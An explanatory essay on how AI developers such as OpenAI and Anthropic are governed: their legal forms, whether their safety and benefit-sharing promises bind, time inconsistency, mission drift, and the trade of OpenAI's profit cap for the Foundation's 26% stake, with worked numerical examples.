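# How AI developers can be bound to share benefits broadly and put safety first

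## AI companies, their legal forms and the promises they make

The corporate governance of AI developers is the set of rules that determine who controls the organisations building advanced AI and whose interests those people must serve. It attracts unusual attention because several of these organisations promise more than a financial return to investors. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit in 2015. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) "benefits all of humanity". Anthropic makes the Claude models and joined the stock market in November 2026. Its charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's "long-term benefit". The company quoted that purpose to investors in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*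 (2026), the disclosure document that a US company files before selling shares to the public.

Here, a mission means the purpose written into an organisation's charter, the founding document it files with a state government. Directors have to follow the charter. Companies also describe their aims more loosely in public statements, and they can change that wording whenever they like. When Anthropic announced a new trustee, for instance, it gave its mission as "ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI". How strongly even a charter purpose binds a company depends on company law, mainly on who appoints the directors, who can rewrite the charter and who can go to court over it.

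### The ordinary company

A company, or corporation, is an organisation that the law treats as a person separate from its owners. It can hold property, sign contracts, borrow money and be sued in its own name. Its owners, called stockholders, hold shares. A share normally carries a vote, a claim on part of any profits the company pays out, and a claim on part of whatever remains if the company closes and settles its debts. Stockholders have limited liability, which means that someone who paid $1,000 for shares can lose the $1,000 but owes nothing more, however much damage the company does.

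Stockholders seldom run the business. They elect a board of directors, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive, oversees the managers and approves the largest decisions. Stockholders vote directly on only a few fundamental matters, such as a merger or a change to the charter.

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for a defined purpose or group. Loyalty means they may not use their position to enrich themselves at the company's expense, and care means they must inform themselves before they decide. In Delaware, whose law governs most large US companies, directors owe this duty to the corporation and its stockholders. Judges will not normally second-guess an informed decision that directors made in good faith and without a personal stake in the result. An ordinary board can therefore pay for safety research or delay a product if it can explain the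 choice as good for the company in the long run. On the usual reading of Delaware law, it may not openly sacrifice stockholders' money for the sake of outsiders.

The traditional argument for putting stockholders first is that employees, lenders and suppliers already have contracts that fix what the company owes them, while stockholders get only what is left over. Stockholders therefore lose first when managers do badly and gain most when they do well, which gives them a reason to watch managers closely. Regulation and lawsuits are supposed to protect everyone else.

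Many technology companies, though, issue several classes of shares with different voting rights, so that founders keep control after they have sold most of the company. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, took over his AI developer xAI in February 2026. It proposed to sell shares with one vote each to the public, while the Class B shares, most of them Musk's, carry ten. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put his voting power after the offering at about 82.4%. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), an association of pension funds and other large investors, objected to a rule that would let Class B holders elect 51% of the directors as long as any Class B share existed.

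The same tools can serve a mission. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of the business, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27%, but special voting rights let it appoint every director. Its power to dismiss them is a little weaker, since Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over the restructuring, describes that right as non-exclusive. Anthropic's filing created five classes of common stock and offered one to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, traced parts of the design to founder-controlled companies. Unequal voting can protect a public purpose or one person's plans, depending on what the holder of the votes cares about.

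A duty also needs someone who can enforce it. Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim before a court, and a person without it will lose even if the complaint is a good one. When directors harm their own company, stockholders can usually bring a derivative action, a lawsuit on the company's behalf in which any damages go to the company. Companies can sometimes limit this right. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024 and, as Fortune (2026) reported, changed its bylaws to bar derivative actions by any stockholder with less than 3% of the shares. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake is worth $30 billion. Customers, neighbours and the general public have no standing to enforce directors' duties at an ordinary company. They can sue only if the company has wronged them directly, for example by injuring them or breaking a contract with them.

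### Charities, public benefit corporations and trusts

A nonprofit is an organisation that has no stockholders and may earn profits but not pay them out to the people who control it. A charity is a nonprofit with a purpose legally recognised as good for the public, such as education or scientific research, and it usually gets tax exemptions in return. The directors can often amend that purpose, but money the charity already holds must still be used for the purposes for which it was received, and a large change may need the consent of a court or of the state's chief lawyer, the attorney general. The attorney general is also the main person who can sue when a charity ignores its purpose, since donors and the public ordinarily cannot.

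A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter states a public benefit. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit. The board can change that benefit or drop the PBC form with a stockholder vote and without any outsider's agreement. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in Delaware only those with a minimum holding, so other people affected by the company's conduct cannot.

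xAI gives an example of how light the form can be. Musk set the company up in Nevada in 2023 as a PBC. In May 2024 it gave up that status, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, and it did so while Musk was in litigation with OpenAI.

In a trust, one party hands property to trustees, who must manage it for named beneficiaries or for a purpose. If the property includes shares, the trustees cast the votes that come with them. The founding document normally sets out who can amend the terms, and if it does not, the trustees may have to ask a court. Beneficiaries can sue trustees who ignore the terms, and an attorney general can do so for a charitable trust. A trust with a non-charitable purpose may have no beneficiaries, so the founding document or a court must name someone to enforce it.

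Developers can combine these forms. OpenAI has placed a PBC under a charity. Anthropic is a PBC in which a trust elects most of the directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes this arrangement as a way to give directors the right "accountability and incentives" at key moments.

### Why the ordinary form may not be enough

Anthropic said it set up the trust because it expected the consequences of some of its decisions "to reach far beyond Anthropic". The OpenAI Foundation gave a similar reason when it appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to its board in September 2026. It praised him for treating catastrophe from advanced AI as a real possibility and for believing that companies should prepare for dangerous capabilities before their models have them.

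Limited liability can give stockholders a financial reason to favor risks that are bad for the world as a whole. Suppose that a company worth $100 billion is deciding whether to release a new model. The release has a 99% chance of adding $20 billion to the company's value and a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage in all, including the loss of the company. The stockholders can lose no more than the $100 billion, so their expected gain is 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 100, or $18.8 billion. The expected result for the world is 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 10,000, a loss of $80.2 billion. Directors who answer only to stockholders would therefore have a financial case for releasing the model. The numbers are invented, but the two results differ in this way whenever the possible damage far exceeds what the company is worth.

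Drug makers and airlines can also kill people, and most of them are ordinary companies. Regulators check drugs before they are sold and aircraft before they fly, and courts make the companies pay for accidents, which they can usually afford. The argument for a special legal form is therefore strongest where regulation is weak or where the harm could be greater than any company could pay for. Strict licensing of AI models would weaken this argument.

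If AI comes to do a large share of the world's paid work, its developers could earn more than any company has before, and in an ordinary company all of that profit belongs to the stockholders in proportion to their shares. Whether a developer fulfills a promise to benefit humanity would then depend partly on who owns its stock. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), presented the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, as the answer, because the charity has more to spend when the business does better. The other 74% belongs to Microsoft, employees and other investors. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a US public fund that would receive half the stock of the big AI companies, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* reported.

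Developers also need large sums of money before any such profits arrive. SpaceX's AI segment, which includes the social network X, took in $3.2 billion of revenue in 2025 and spent $12.7 billion on capital equipment. In the first three months of 2026, it took in $818 million and spent another $7.7 billion on equipment. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI*, 2026). From the company's later filing, Mowshowitz counted about $141 billion raised in total and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

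Few donors can give on that scale, which is largely why developers that began with charitable aims have taken on investors. Investors can ask for votes, board seats or changes to the company's structure before they invest, and a developer that will need more funding next year has reason to listen even to investors without formal rights. Staff who own shares have a similar interest in the company's value. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned four days later, after what *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes as an employee revolt and huge pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

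This dependence can ease when a company has enough cash to refuse an investor. Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic still held $131 billion of the money it had raised and had a positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, although its $800 billion of commitments is several times that amount. A stock-market listing changes the pressure, since anyone can then buy or sell the shares and their price reacts to news within minutes. Axios suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's stock at a discount because of its duties as a PBC. OpenAI may face the same judgement if it lists. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that it had confidentially filed for a listing in June 2026 but had not decided on a date.

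### The main developers in December 2026

The largest American developers range from a company controlled by a charity to one in which a single person controls more than four-fifths of the votes. Their names can also change. xAI became SpaceXAI in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*), and in October Musk announced that it would be renamed again, to SpaceXSI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*).

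The missions in the table differ in legal weight. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Allen Institute for AI (a research charity in Seattle) have legal forms that require a stated purpose, which their directors must take into account. At Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceX and Alibaba, the mission statement is management's description of the business's purpose, and management can rewrite it.

| Developer | Legal form | Who elects the board | Stated mission |
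| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation appoints all directors | Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC, listed on the stock market | A trust elects four of seven directors; the founders control the vote on the other three | Develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit |
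| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation | Alphabet's stockholders; founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes | Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity |
| Meta | Ordinary listed corporation | Stockholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | Build the future of human connection and the technology behind it |
| xAI, within SpaceX | Part of an ordinary Texas corporation | Stockholders; Elon Musk holds about 82% of the votes | Make life multiplanetary, understand the universe and spread consciousness to the stars |
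| Alibaba (Qwen models) | Cayman Islands company, listed in New York and Hong Kong | Shareholders, but a partnership of senior managers can nominate a majority | Make it easy to do business anywhere |
| Allen Institute for AI | US charity | No stockholders; the charity's own bylaws govern appointments | Build breakthrough AI to solve the world's biggest problems |

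## When a promise becomes a structural commitment

A structural commitment is one that rests on rules, rights or ownership that the organisation's current leaders cannot change alone. It does not have to be permanent. Stockholders, trustees, courts or a government may be able to alter it, as long as the chief executive and the board need the agreement of someone independent of them.

Leaders can make a promise sincerely and still be free to drop it, and their successors may never have believed in it. Good conduct is evidence about the current leaders, but it doesn't bind those successors. Publishing a policy adds some pressure, since a company that breaks its own written rules may lose staff and customers, but the people who wrote the policy can usually rewrite it.

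OpenAI has both a published policy and a structural commitment. The policy, its safety framework, sets out which risks the company tests for and how it responds. An internal group recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The structural commitment is the power of the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board, which, as Stokel-Walker explains, can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own thresholds. That power is in an agreement with California's attorney general, so management could not remove it alone.

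### Five tests

How firmly a commitment binds depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Is the obligation specific enough that someone could show a breach?
2. Who can amend it?
3. Who can enforce it?
4. Can the enforcer see what is happening?
5. Does it still bind when keeping it is expensive?

From 2023 onwards, the White House obtained eight voluntary promises from leading AI companies, but they were vaguely worded. In one, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) could not score such sentences directly, so in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* they split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The 16 signatories averaged 53%, with scores ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. A company that kept a promise without saying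 so would have scored zero on it, so the results measure disclosure as well as conduct.

Developers can also remove precise wording later. Google DeepMind's framework has a danger threshold for models that speed up AI research, and one version gave a doubling of 2020–2024 rates as an example. The next version referred only to "historical rates". *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) identified this change by comparing successive safety frameworks from seven developers. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, about 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share falls to a little under half if the 173 commitments that developers added are included. Language models did much of the coding of these changes, and no second person repeated it independently. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), laboratories revise such voluntary commitments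 unilaterally, and when one loosens its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow.

An enforcer needs both standing to sue and a motive to do so. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, points to a weak motive for enforcement in the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors. According to the company's legal advisers, the trust agreement lets the company and certain large, long-term stockholders sue the trustees. Stockholders who might well sue trustees for damaging the business would have little reason to sue them for allowing an unsafe but profitable strategy.

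Even a motivated enforcer needs to know what has changed. Zhu checked whether readers could have learned of each change from the developer's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post. For 64% of material changes, the account did not identify the change and its direction, and for 30% it did not even mention the type of commitment involved. Weakenings went unidentified more often (70%) than strengthenings (52%). xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. California law requires large developers to publish a modified framework with a justification within 30 days, but a justification can be complete without listing what changed. Outsiders see even less of what happens inside the company. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed because the law requires it to publish so little.

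The question about expense is the hardest to answer in advance, because most promises cost little on the day a company makes them.

### Time inconsistency

An honest promise can fail once keeping it requires a sacrifice. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that was rational to announce can be irrational to carry out later, even though nobody's goals have changed. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) described the problem for governments. The paper opened up a field that earned them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics, according to Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*.

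One of their examples is a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. If people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere. But once houses are standing on the plain, the government's best choice is to protect them. People foresee this and build there anyway, and the army's engineers then build the dams. The government makes a sensible choice at each step, yet ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid. A law against building on the plain would have prevented this.

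A model with two periods makes the gap exact. Let S be social welfare, π₂ the government's policy in the second period, and x₁ and x₂ what people choose to do in each period. A government that waits until the second period sets π₂ so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

It ignores x₁, because people have already made their first choices. The best plan as seen from the beginning adds another term to the left-hand side:

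(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

This term measures how much the expectation of later policy changes earlier behaviour, such as building houses on the plain in the example. Whenever it is not zero, the government does better by binding itself in advance. Discretion, which means choosing what is best in the current situation, is enough to cause the problem. Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem does not depend on policymakers being "stupid or evil".

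A safety promise can have the same form, because staff, customers and regulators rely on it before anyone knows what keeping it will cost. Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that fails a safety test until it has fixed the fault. The promise brings in $2 billion of business from customers who trust it. The developer estimates a 10% chance that its next model will fail, which would mean a delay costing $5 billion. The expected cost of keeping the promise is therefore $0.5 billion, and the expected net gain from making it is $1.5 billion. If the model then fails, the developer already has the $2 billion. Breaking the promise would cost it $1 billion in lost reputation but avoid the $5 billion delay, so it would save $4 billion by releasing the model anyway.

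What happens next depends on who may waive the rule. A chief executive who can waive it alone and cares only about the company's value will do so for the $4 billion. If the board has to consent, more people must hear the reasons and a cautious director may object, but the stockholders who elect the directors would receive the $4 billion, so the board will probably agree. If a waiver instead needs the consent of an independent body whose members own no shares and whom the company cannot dismiss, those members gain nothing from the release and can consider how dangerous the fault is. They may still agree to the waiver, for instance because the test itself was defective. With $4 billion at stake, the company also has a strong incentive to press them, or to look for friendlier members when their terms end.

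A larger penalty for breaking the promise would also work. If a contract imposed a penalty of more than $4 billion on top of the lost reputation, even a chief executive interested only in money would accept the delay. This depends on outsiders finding out about the breach. With only a one-in-four chance of discovery, the penalty and the lost reputation together would have to exceed $20 billion for the expected loss to exceed $5 billion, so the penalty alone would have to exceed $19 billion.

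Customers will not pay $2 billion for the promise if they know the chief executive can waive the rule. A company that intends to keep its promise can therefore profit by giving someone else the power to waive the rule.

### Mission drift

Time inconsistency can defeat a promise even when nobody's aims change. In mission drift, commercial or other aims gradually replace an organisation's founding purpose, and its leaders may eventually no longer see a promise to break. The concept comes largely from research on social enterprises, which fund a social mission by trading. Battilana gives microfinance lenders and fair-trade retailers as examples. A lender founded to serve very poor borrowers can earn more from larger loans to slightly richer ones, and each step in that direction looks like ordinary good management.

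Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014), in *The governance of social enterprises*, argue that the boards of these organisations must answer for both social and commercial performance, and to several groups with different interests. Cornforth (2014), in *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises*, sorts the possible defences against mission drift into those that put social and commercial work in separate parts of the organisation and those that combine them, for example through careful selection of staff. An AI developer can separate its charitable grants from its business, but it can hardly separate safety, because the same model has to earn money and be safe.

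This research is of limited help in choosing a legal form. Wolf and Mair (2019) observed that scholars saw governance as a key to staying on mission but still knew little about which mechanisms work. The history of long-lived foundations also provides some evidence.

### The "amoral drift" argument

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies these ideas to OpenAI and Anthropic. It argues that both companies protected their missions from stockholders but not from employees and suppliers with large financial stakes.

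The argument starts from a claim in Hart and Zingales's *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) that markets push companies with a social purpose towards profit. Hart and Zingales coined the phrase "amoral drift" for this. In one of their examples, a company can make $100 cleanly, or $150 while causing $60 of pollution. A bidder offers $120 for all the shares and announces that holdouts will later get only $110. Small stockholders each reason that their own decision will not affect the outcome, so even those who would have voted against pollution sell. The bidder switches to the dirty method and gains $30. Nobody has a similar reason to buy the dirty company for $150 and clean it up, because it would then be worth only $100.

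Hart and Zingales concede that this danger has shrunk. Delaware courts have made two-price offers very difficult, and modern takeover defences in effect force a bidder to win a vote first. They think some drift may remain because many directors wrongly believe that the law requires them to maximise the share price. Their paper is a theoretical model, so it shows how drift could happen but not how often it does.

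In early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had defences built specifically against stockholders. OpenAI had its nonprofit board and a cap on investors' profits, and Anthropic had its trust.

The chapter then claims that skilled researchers and suppliers of computing power hold the greater power because the company cannot replace what they provide. This is its best-supported premise. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. More than 700 employees joined the staff revolt after his dismissal in 2023, according to Gadinis (2026), a set of lecture slides on corporate law and AI.

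Young companies have little cash, so they pay these people partly in shares, which makes them what the chapter calls "superstakeholders". An employee on a fixed salary has some reason to prefer caution, because they gain little if a risk succeeds and may lose their job if it fails. Shares give an employee much more to gain from success. A sale of employees' shares in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Employees therefore had a motive to put profit first, but that doesn't show the motive decided what they did, since they may also have trusted Altman or thought that the board had acted badly. The chapter says that it "can only speculate" about the episode. An independent review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust and found that safety concerns had not prompted it, so the conflict may not have been between safety and profit.

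Finally, the chapter argues that neither structure restrains superstakeholders. No charter can stop people from resigning, but a board can change how it pays them. One proposal is to award employees more shares if the company meets safety goals, with an outside body such as Anthropic's trust deciding whether it has met them. But such awards typically run for three years, and some dangers may take much longer to appear. Another proposal is to raise money through debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute the holdings of everyone who had pushed for the change. This would work like the penalty in the $5 billion example, but according to the chapter, too few investors would probably buy the debt.

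The conclusion that both companies "will likely still experience amoral drift" therefore depends on the further assumption that people with shares will usually choose money when it conflicts with the mission. Some of the facts have also changed. Anthropic now has public stockholders, although its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a company with more than $100 billion in hand can pay in cash. The argument still shows a weakness that a reader of the charter would miss, which is that a board's formal right to refuse is less effective if people it cannot replace would leave when it refused.

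### Three hard cases

An ordinary company may test every model carefully, delay releases when it finds faults and tell the public what it found, but it has no structural commitment to safety, because the next chief executive could end these practices in a week. It may still be the safest developer in the industry. Structure matters mainly to people who must rely on the company for many years, through changes of leadership and shortages of money.

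A company could have a charter purpose, independent trustees and a safety committee, yet the trustees might rarely meet and the committee might approve whatever management proposes. Its structural commitment would be real but would cover less than it appears to, because it guarantees who may decide but places almost no requirements on what they decide. Gadinis makes this point about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose structures give discretion to people committed to the mission without dictating how they use it. Such a company does well on amendment but badly on specificity and probably on enforcement.

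A promise can also pass all five tests and still be a mistake, because the term "structural commitment" describes only how firmly a promise binds. OpenAI's original certificate of 2015 stated that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Suppose its founders had left out the last two words and imposed a strict duty to publish every model, enforceable in court and impossible to amend. That duty would be a structural commitment, and it would now require OpenAI to release models that can break into computer networks, even if everyone involved thought this harmful.

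### The case for flexibility

Nobody drafting a charter can foresee what an AI developer will face in ten years. Hart and Zingales think a complete charter is probably infeasible for any company, because the right decision will depend on circumstances that are hard to describe. They also warn that protecting a board from removal protects incompetent managers. This can ruin a business, though it may matter little in a charitable foundation, whose decisions are mostly about where to give money.

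Knowledge about safety also changes. A test that looked essential in 2024 may have turned out to measure nothing useful, and a developer that drops it has improved its framework even though it now has fewer commitments. Some of the weakenings that Zhu counted may be improvements of this kind, and Zhu's paper draws no conclusion about motives. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that outsiders can hardly tell adaptation from weakening when companies give no reasons. Anthropic explained at length why it loosened its unilateral commitments in 2026, but readers can still disagree about whether the change was adaptation or weakening.

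Competition strengthens the case. In the $5 billion example, the delay protects the public only if customers wait. If they move to a rival that runs no such test, the careful company loses revenue and influence, and the dangerous capability still reaches the market. Hart and Zingales raise the same possibility for a clean producer competing with a dirty one that has lower costs. They leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway.

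Waiting also has value. *Dynamic commitment and imperfect policy rules*, a working paper on government policy, points out that a government that does not commit today can still commit tomorrow. Greater uncertainty therefore favours keeping the existing regime. For a developer with no binding rules, this is an argument for delay. The argument is weaker if the developer may soon lose the chance to commit, for example because its founders expect to sell voting shares to investors who would block a commitment. The same result also counts against hastily removing an existing commitment.

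Much of this case is against fixed rules that nobody may waive. Kydland and Prescott themselves wanted simple rules, so that any departure would be obvious, and wanted them to be slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that new economic rules might take effect only after two years. Two years would span several generations of AI models, so a shorter delay, public notice and a narrow emergency exception would suit AI companies better.

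A commitment can also keep some flexibility by fixing who decides and leaving the decision open. Brookings (2016), a research institute in Washington, ranks the ways governments bind themselves. An independent institution such as a central bank is the strongest, a published target is weaker, and formal public advice is the weakest. A central bank can change interest rates whenever conditions change, but the politicians who created it cannot simply order it to. Brookings also warns against over-commitment, or tying policy too tightly to one goal.

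The success of this kind of delegation depends entirely on the people who receive the power. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School criticize it for this reason in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (abstract on LexBlog). They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic take money from profit-seeking investors and then let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to sacrifice. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) likewise describes investors as supplying capital without final authority over the balance between commercial and social aims. Fried and Reiter find only one precedent, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's under Unilever's ownership, where they say the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. One case is not enough to tell how often such guardians fail, but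 trustees who choose their own successors and whom nobody else can remove could defend a mistaken view of the mission indefinitely.

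## What sharing the benefits of AI broadly would require

The phrase "benefits all of humanity" in OpenAI's mission is so vague that hardly anyone could prove a breach. It does not specify what people should receive, which people count, or what their situation should be compared with.

The word "all" has several readings, which differ in who must be better off with AI than under some alternative. The loosest requires only that total gains exceed total losses, so a company could meet it by making a few hundred people enormously rich. The strictest requires that every person gain, which no large technology has achieved because someone always loses a trade or a business to it. A usable standard falls in between, requiring that most people gain, including most people in poor countries, and that those who lose heavily receive something in return.

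A developer's unusual charter has made a difference only if people gain more than they would have gained from an ordinary company with the same models. Ordinary companies also sell useful products, employ people and pay taxes. Comparing the developer with a world without AI would not show the charter's effect, because almost any useful product counts as a benefit by that standard.

### Use, money, ownership and a say

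A developer can share the use of its models by offering them free or at a low price. It can share money through taxes, grants or cash payments. It can share ownership by giving people stock, which gives them part of all future profits without further gifts. It can also give people a say in its decisions, such as which models to release.

A financial stake in an AI company and a vote on its decisions can be held separately. Amazon owns about 14.6% of Anthropic and Google about 13.4% (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), but their shares carry no vote on general matters. A single share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1% of that vote, and Anthropic says this share has no economic rights. The public could therefore own a tenth of an AI company and have no influence over it.

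The choice of recipients is just as open. *Democratising AI* (2023) lists several aims for spreading AI profits, including keeping the gap between leading and lagging countries from widening, easing the burden of lost jobs, and paying people for the work that went into the models' training data. These aims favour different people. A farmer in Malawi may have lost nothing to AI and written none of the training text, but she is poor. A translator in Berlin may have lost most of her income to models trained on her translations and still be far richer than the farmer. A fund with limited money has to choose between them, and the goal of benefiting "all of humanity" gives no guidance on how to do so.

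### Three test cases

Suppose a billion people use a free chatbot and would each pay $100 a year for it. They receive $100 billion of value a year, none of which appears in the company's revenue. But if a rival offers them a free chatbot worth $90 a year, the company adds only $10 per person, or $10 billion in total. About seven billion people receive nothing directly, some of them because they have no reliable internet connection. A user who loses a $30,000 job to the same models is much worse off overall. Users also can't stop the company from starting to charge or leaving their country. An ordinary company might run the same service for the advertising revenue, so a free product is weak evidence of a special commitment to sharing benefits.

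Suppose a model finds a cure for a disease that 10 million people have. The treatment costs $1,000 to make, and the company charges $100,000, which only a million patients or their insurers can pay. Those million people are better off than they would be without a cure, and nobody is worse off, but up to nine million others miss a treatment they could have had if the company sold it at cost. The company makes a profit of $99 billion. If a charity owns 26% of the company and receives its share of the profit in cash, it has $25.7 billion to spend. It could treat all nine million remaining patients for $9 billion if it could buy the treatment at cost, but only about 257,000 of them with all its money at the list price. A promise to sell at cost in poor countries could therefore do more for these patients than a large charitable shareholding.

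In the third case, a company makes $100 billion in profit, half of it from customers abroad, and pays tax only in the United States at the federal rate of 21%. The US government receives $21 billion, and American voters have some control over how it spends the money. Other countries, where most of humanity lives, receive nothing, even if AI has displaced just as many workers there. In practice, governments tax many foreign companies on what they earn locally, but a developer can serve customers in a country where it has no office or staff, which makes its profit there harder to tax.

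### The profit cap of 2019

A profit cap limits what investors may receive and sends anything above the limit to a stated purpose. OpenAI adopted one in 2019, when it reorganised to take investors' money. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their investment, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would receive anything above that.

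Few investments ever reach such a multiple. Microsoft invested a total of $13 billion in OpenAI, and its stake was worth $135 billion at the time of the 2025 restructuring, roughly ten times as much. So the cap had probably not cost OpenAI's main investor anything. It would have started to matter if AI made OpenAI far more valuable than any company had ever been, which is also the future that OpenAI's mission is about.

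OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025. It had a strong financial reason, since half of a $40 billion investment from the Japanese company SoftBank depended on the restructuring and on lifting the cap. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change and obtained other conditions in return. This history closely fits the pattern of time inconsistency. In 2019 a cap on enormous profits cost investors little because such profits were remote, but once they looked possible, investors were willing to pay a great deal to remove it.

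### Comparing the cap with the 26% stake

The OpenAI Foundation now has a 26% stake in OpenAI instead of the surplus above the cap. The stake was worth $130 billion at the restructuring, when the whole company was worth $500 billion. Whether the charity gained from the exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI eventually becomes.

Let V be the company's final value and C the most that all the capped investors together could claim. Under the cap, the charity would receive V − C, or nothing if V is less than C. Under the stake, it receives 0.26V. The two are equal when

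V − C = 0.26V, or V = C/0.74.

If C is $1 trillion, the total that $10 billion of investment would produce at the 100-fold limit, the two arrangements are equal at a value of about $1.35 trillion.

| Final value of OpenAI | Charity's amount under the cap | Charity's amount under the stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.2 trillion | $200 billion | $312 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | about $351 billion | about $351 billion |
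| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The stake gives the charity $112 billion more than the cap would if OpenAI is worth $1.2 trillion, but $6.4 trillion less if it is worth $10 trillion. If OpenAI will end up worth either $800 billion or $10 trillion, the cap has the higher expected value for the charity when the chance of $10 trillion is more than about 3%.

A charity could still reasonably prefer the stake, because it can fund grants now and has value even if AI doesn't transform the economy. Not For Private Gain (2026) accepts that the stake lets the Foundation begin spending sooner, but regards the restructuring as a whole as a major loss for the public. The disagreement is partly about how likely different outcomes are. Someone who expects AI to produce a few large and fairly normal companies should favor the exchange. OpenAI's leaders have long said they expect something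 much bigger, and by their own expectations the charity gave up a lot.

The example treats C as fixed, although every new investment under the cap would have added to it, and ignores differences between investors' terms. It keeps the Foundation's stake at 26%, but new share issues will reduce that percentage unless the Foundation buys more shares. It assumes that OpenAI would reach the same value with or without the cap, although investors such as SoftBank might have put in less under the cap. It also omits a warrant, listed in OpenAI's description of its structure, that gives the Foundation the right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. At $10 trillion, the warrant could narrow the $6.4 trillion gap by an amount that depends on its terms.

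### What the OpenAI Foundation has given away

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to health and to making society more resilient to AI. It gave no time frame (Fortune, 2026). That December it made its first grants, to 208 community organisations, all in the United States. The grants totalled $40.5 million and paid for work such as technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans (Bloomberg, *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits*, 2025). A second round added $9.5 million, bringing the total to 0.2% of the $25 billion. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, a large Californian grant-maker, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the first grants were "an embarrassingly small amount".

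OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* promised the same programme another $50 million for 2026 and repeated a plan, announced in March, to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would take 25 years to spend. By September 2026 the stake was worth close to $200 billion, so the planned $1 billion was about half a percent of it. The Foundation is not subject to the US rule that private foundations pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would be about $10 billion for a stake of that size.

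The slow start has a reasonable defence. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and new grant-makers can easily waste money. Most of its wealth is also in OpenAI shares, which it would have to sell to fund grants. If the shares were about to triple in value, selling $10 billion of them now would give up $20 billion in gains that could fund later grants.

The argument for waiting is weaker if advanced AI arrives soon, because money for retraining workers or preparing for dangerous capabilities does the most good when it is spent before the need arises. Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call artificial general intelligence by the end of the year. If the Foundation shares that view, it should spend quickly.

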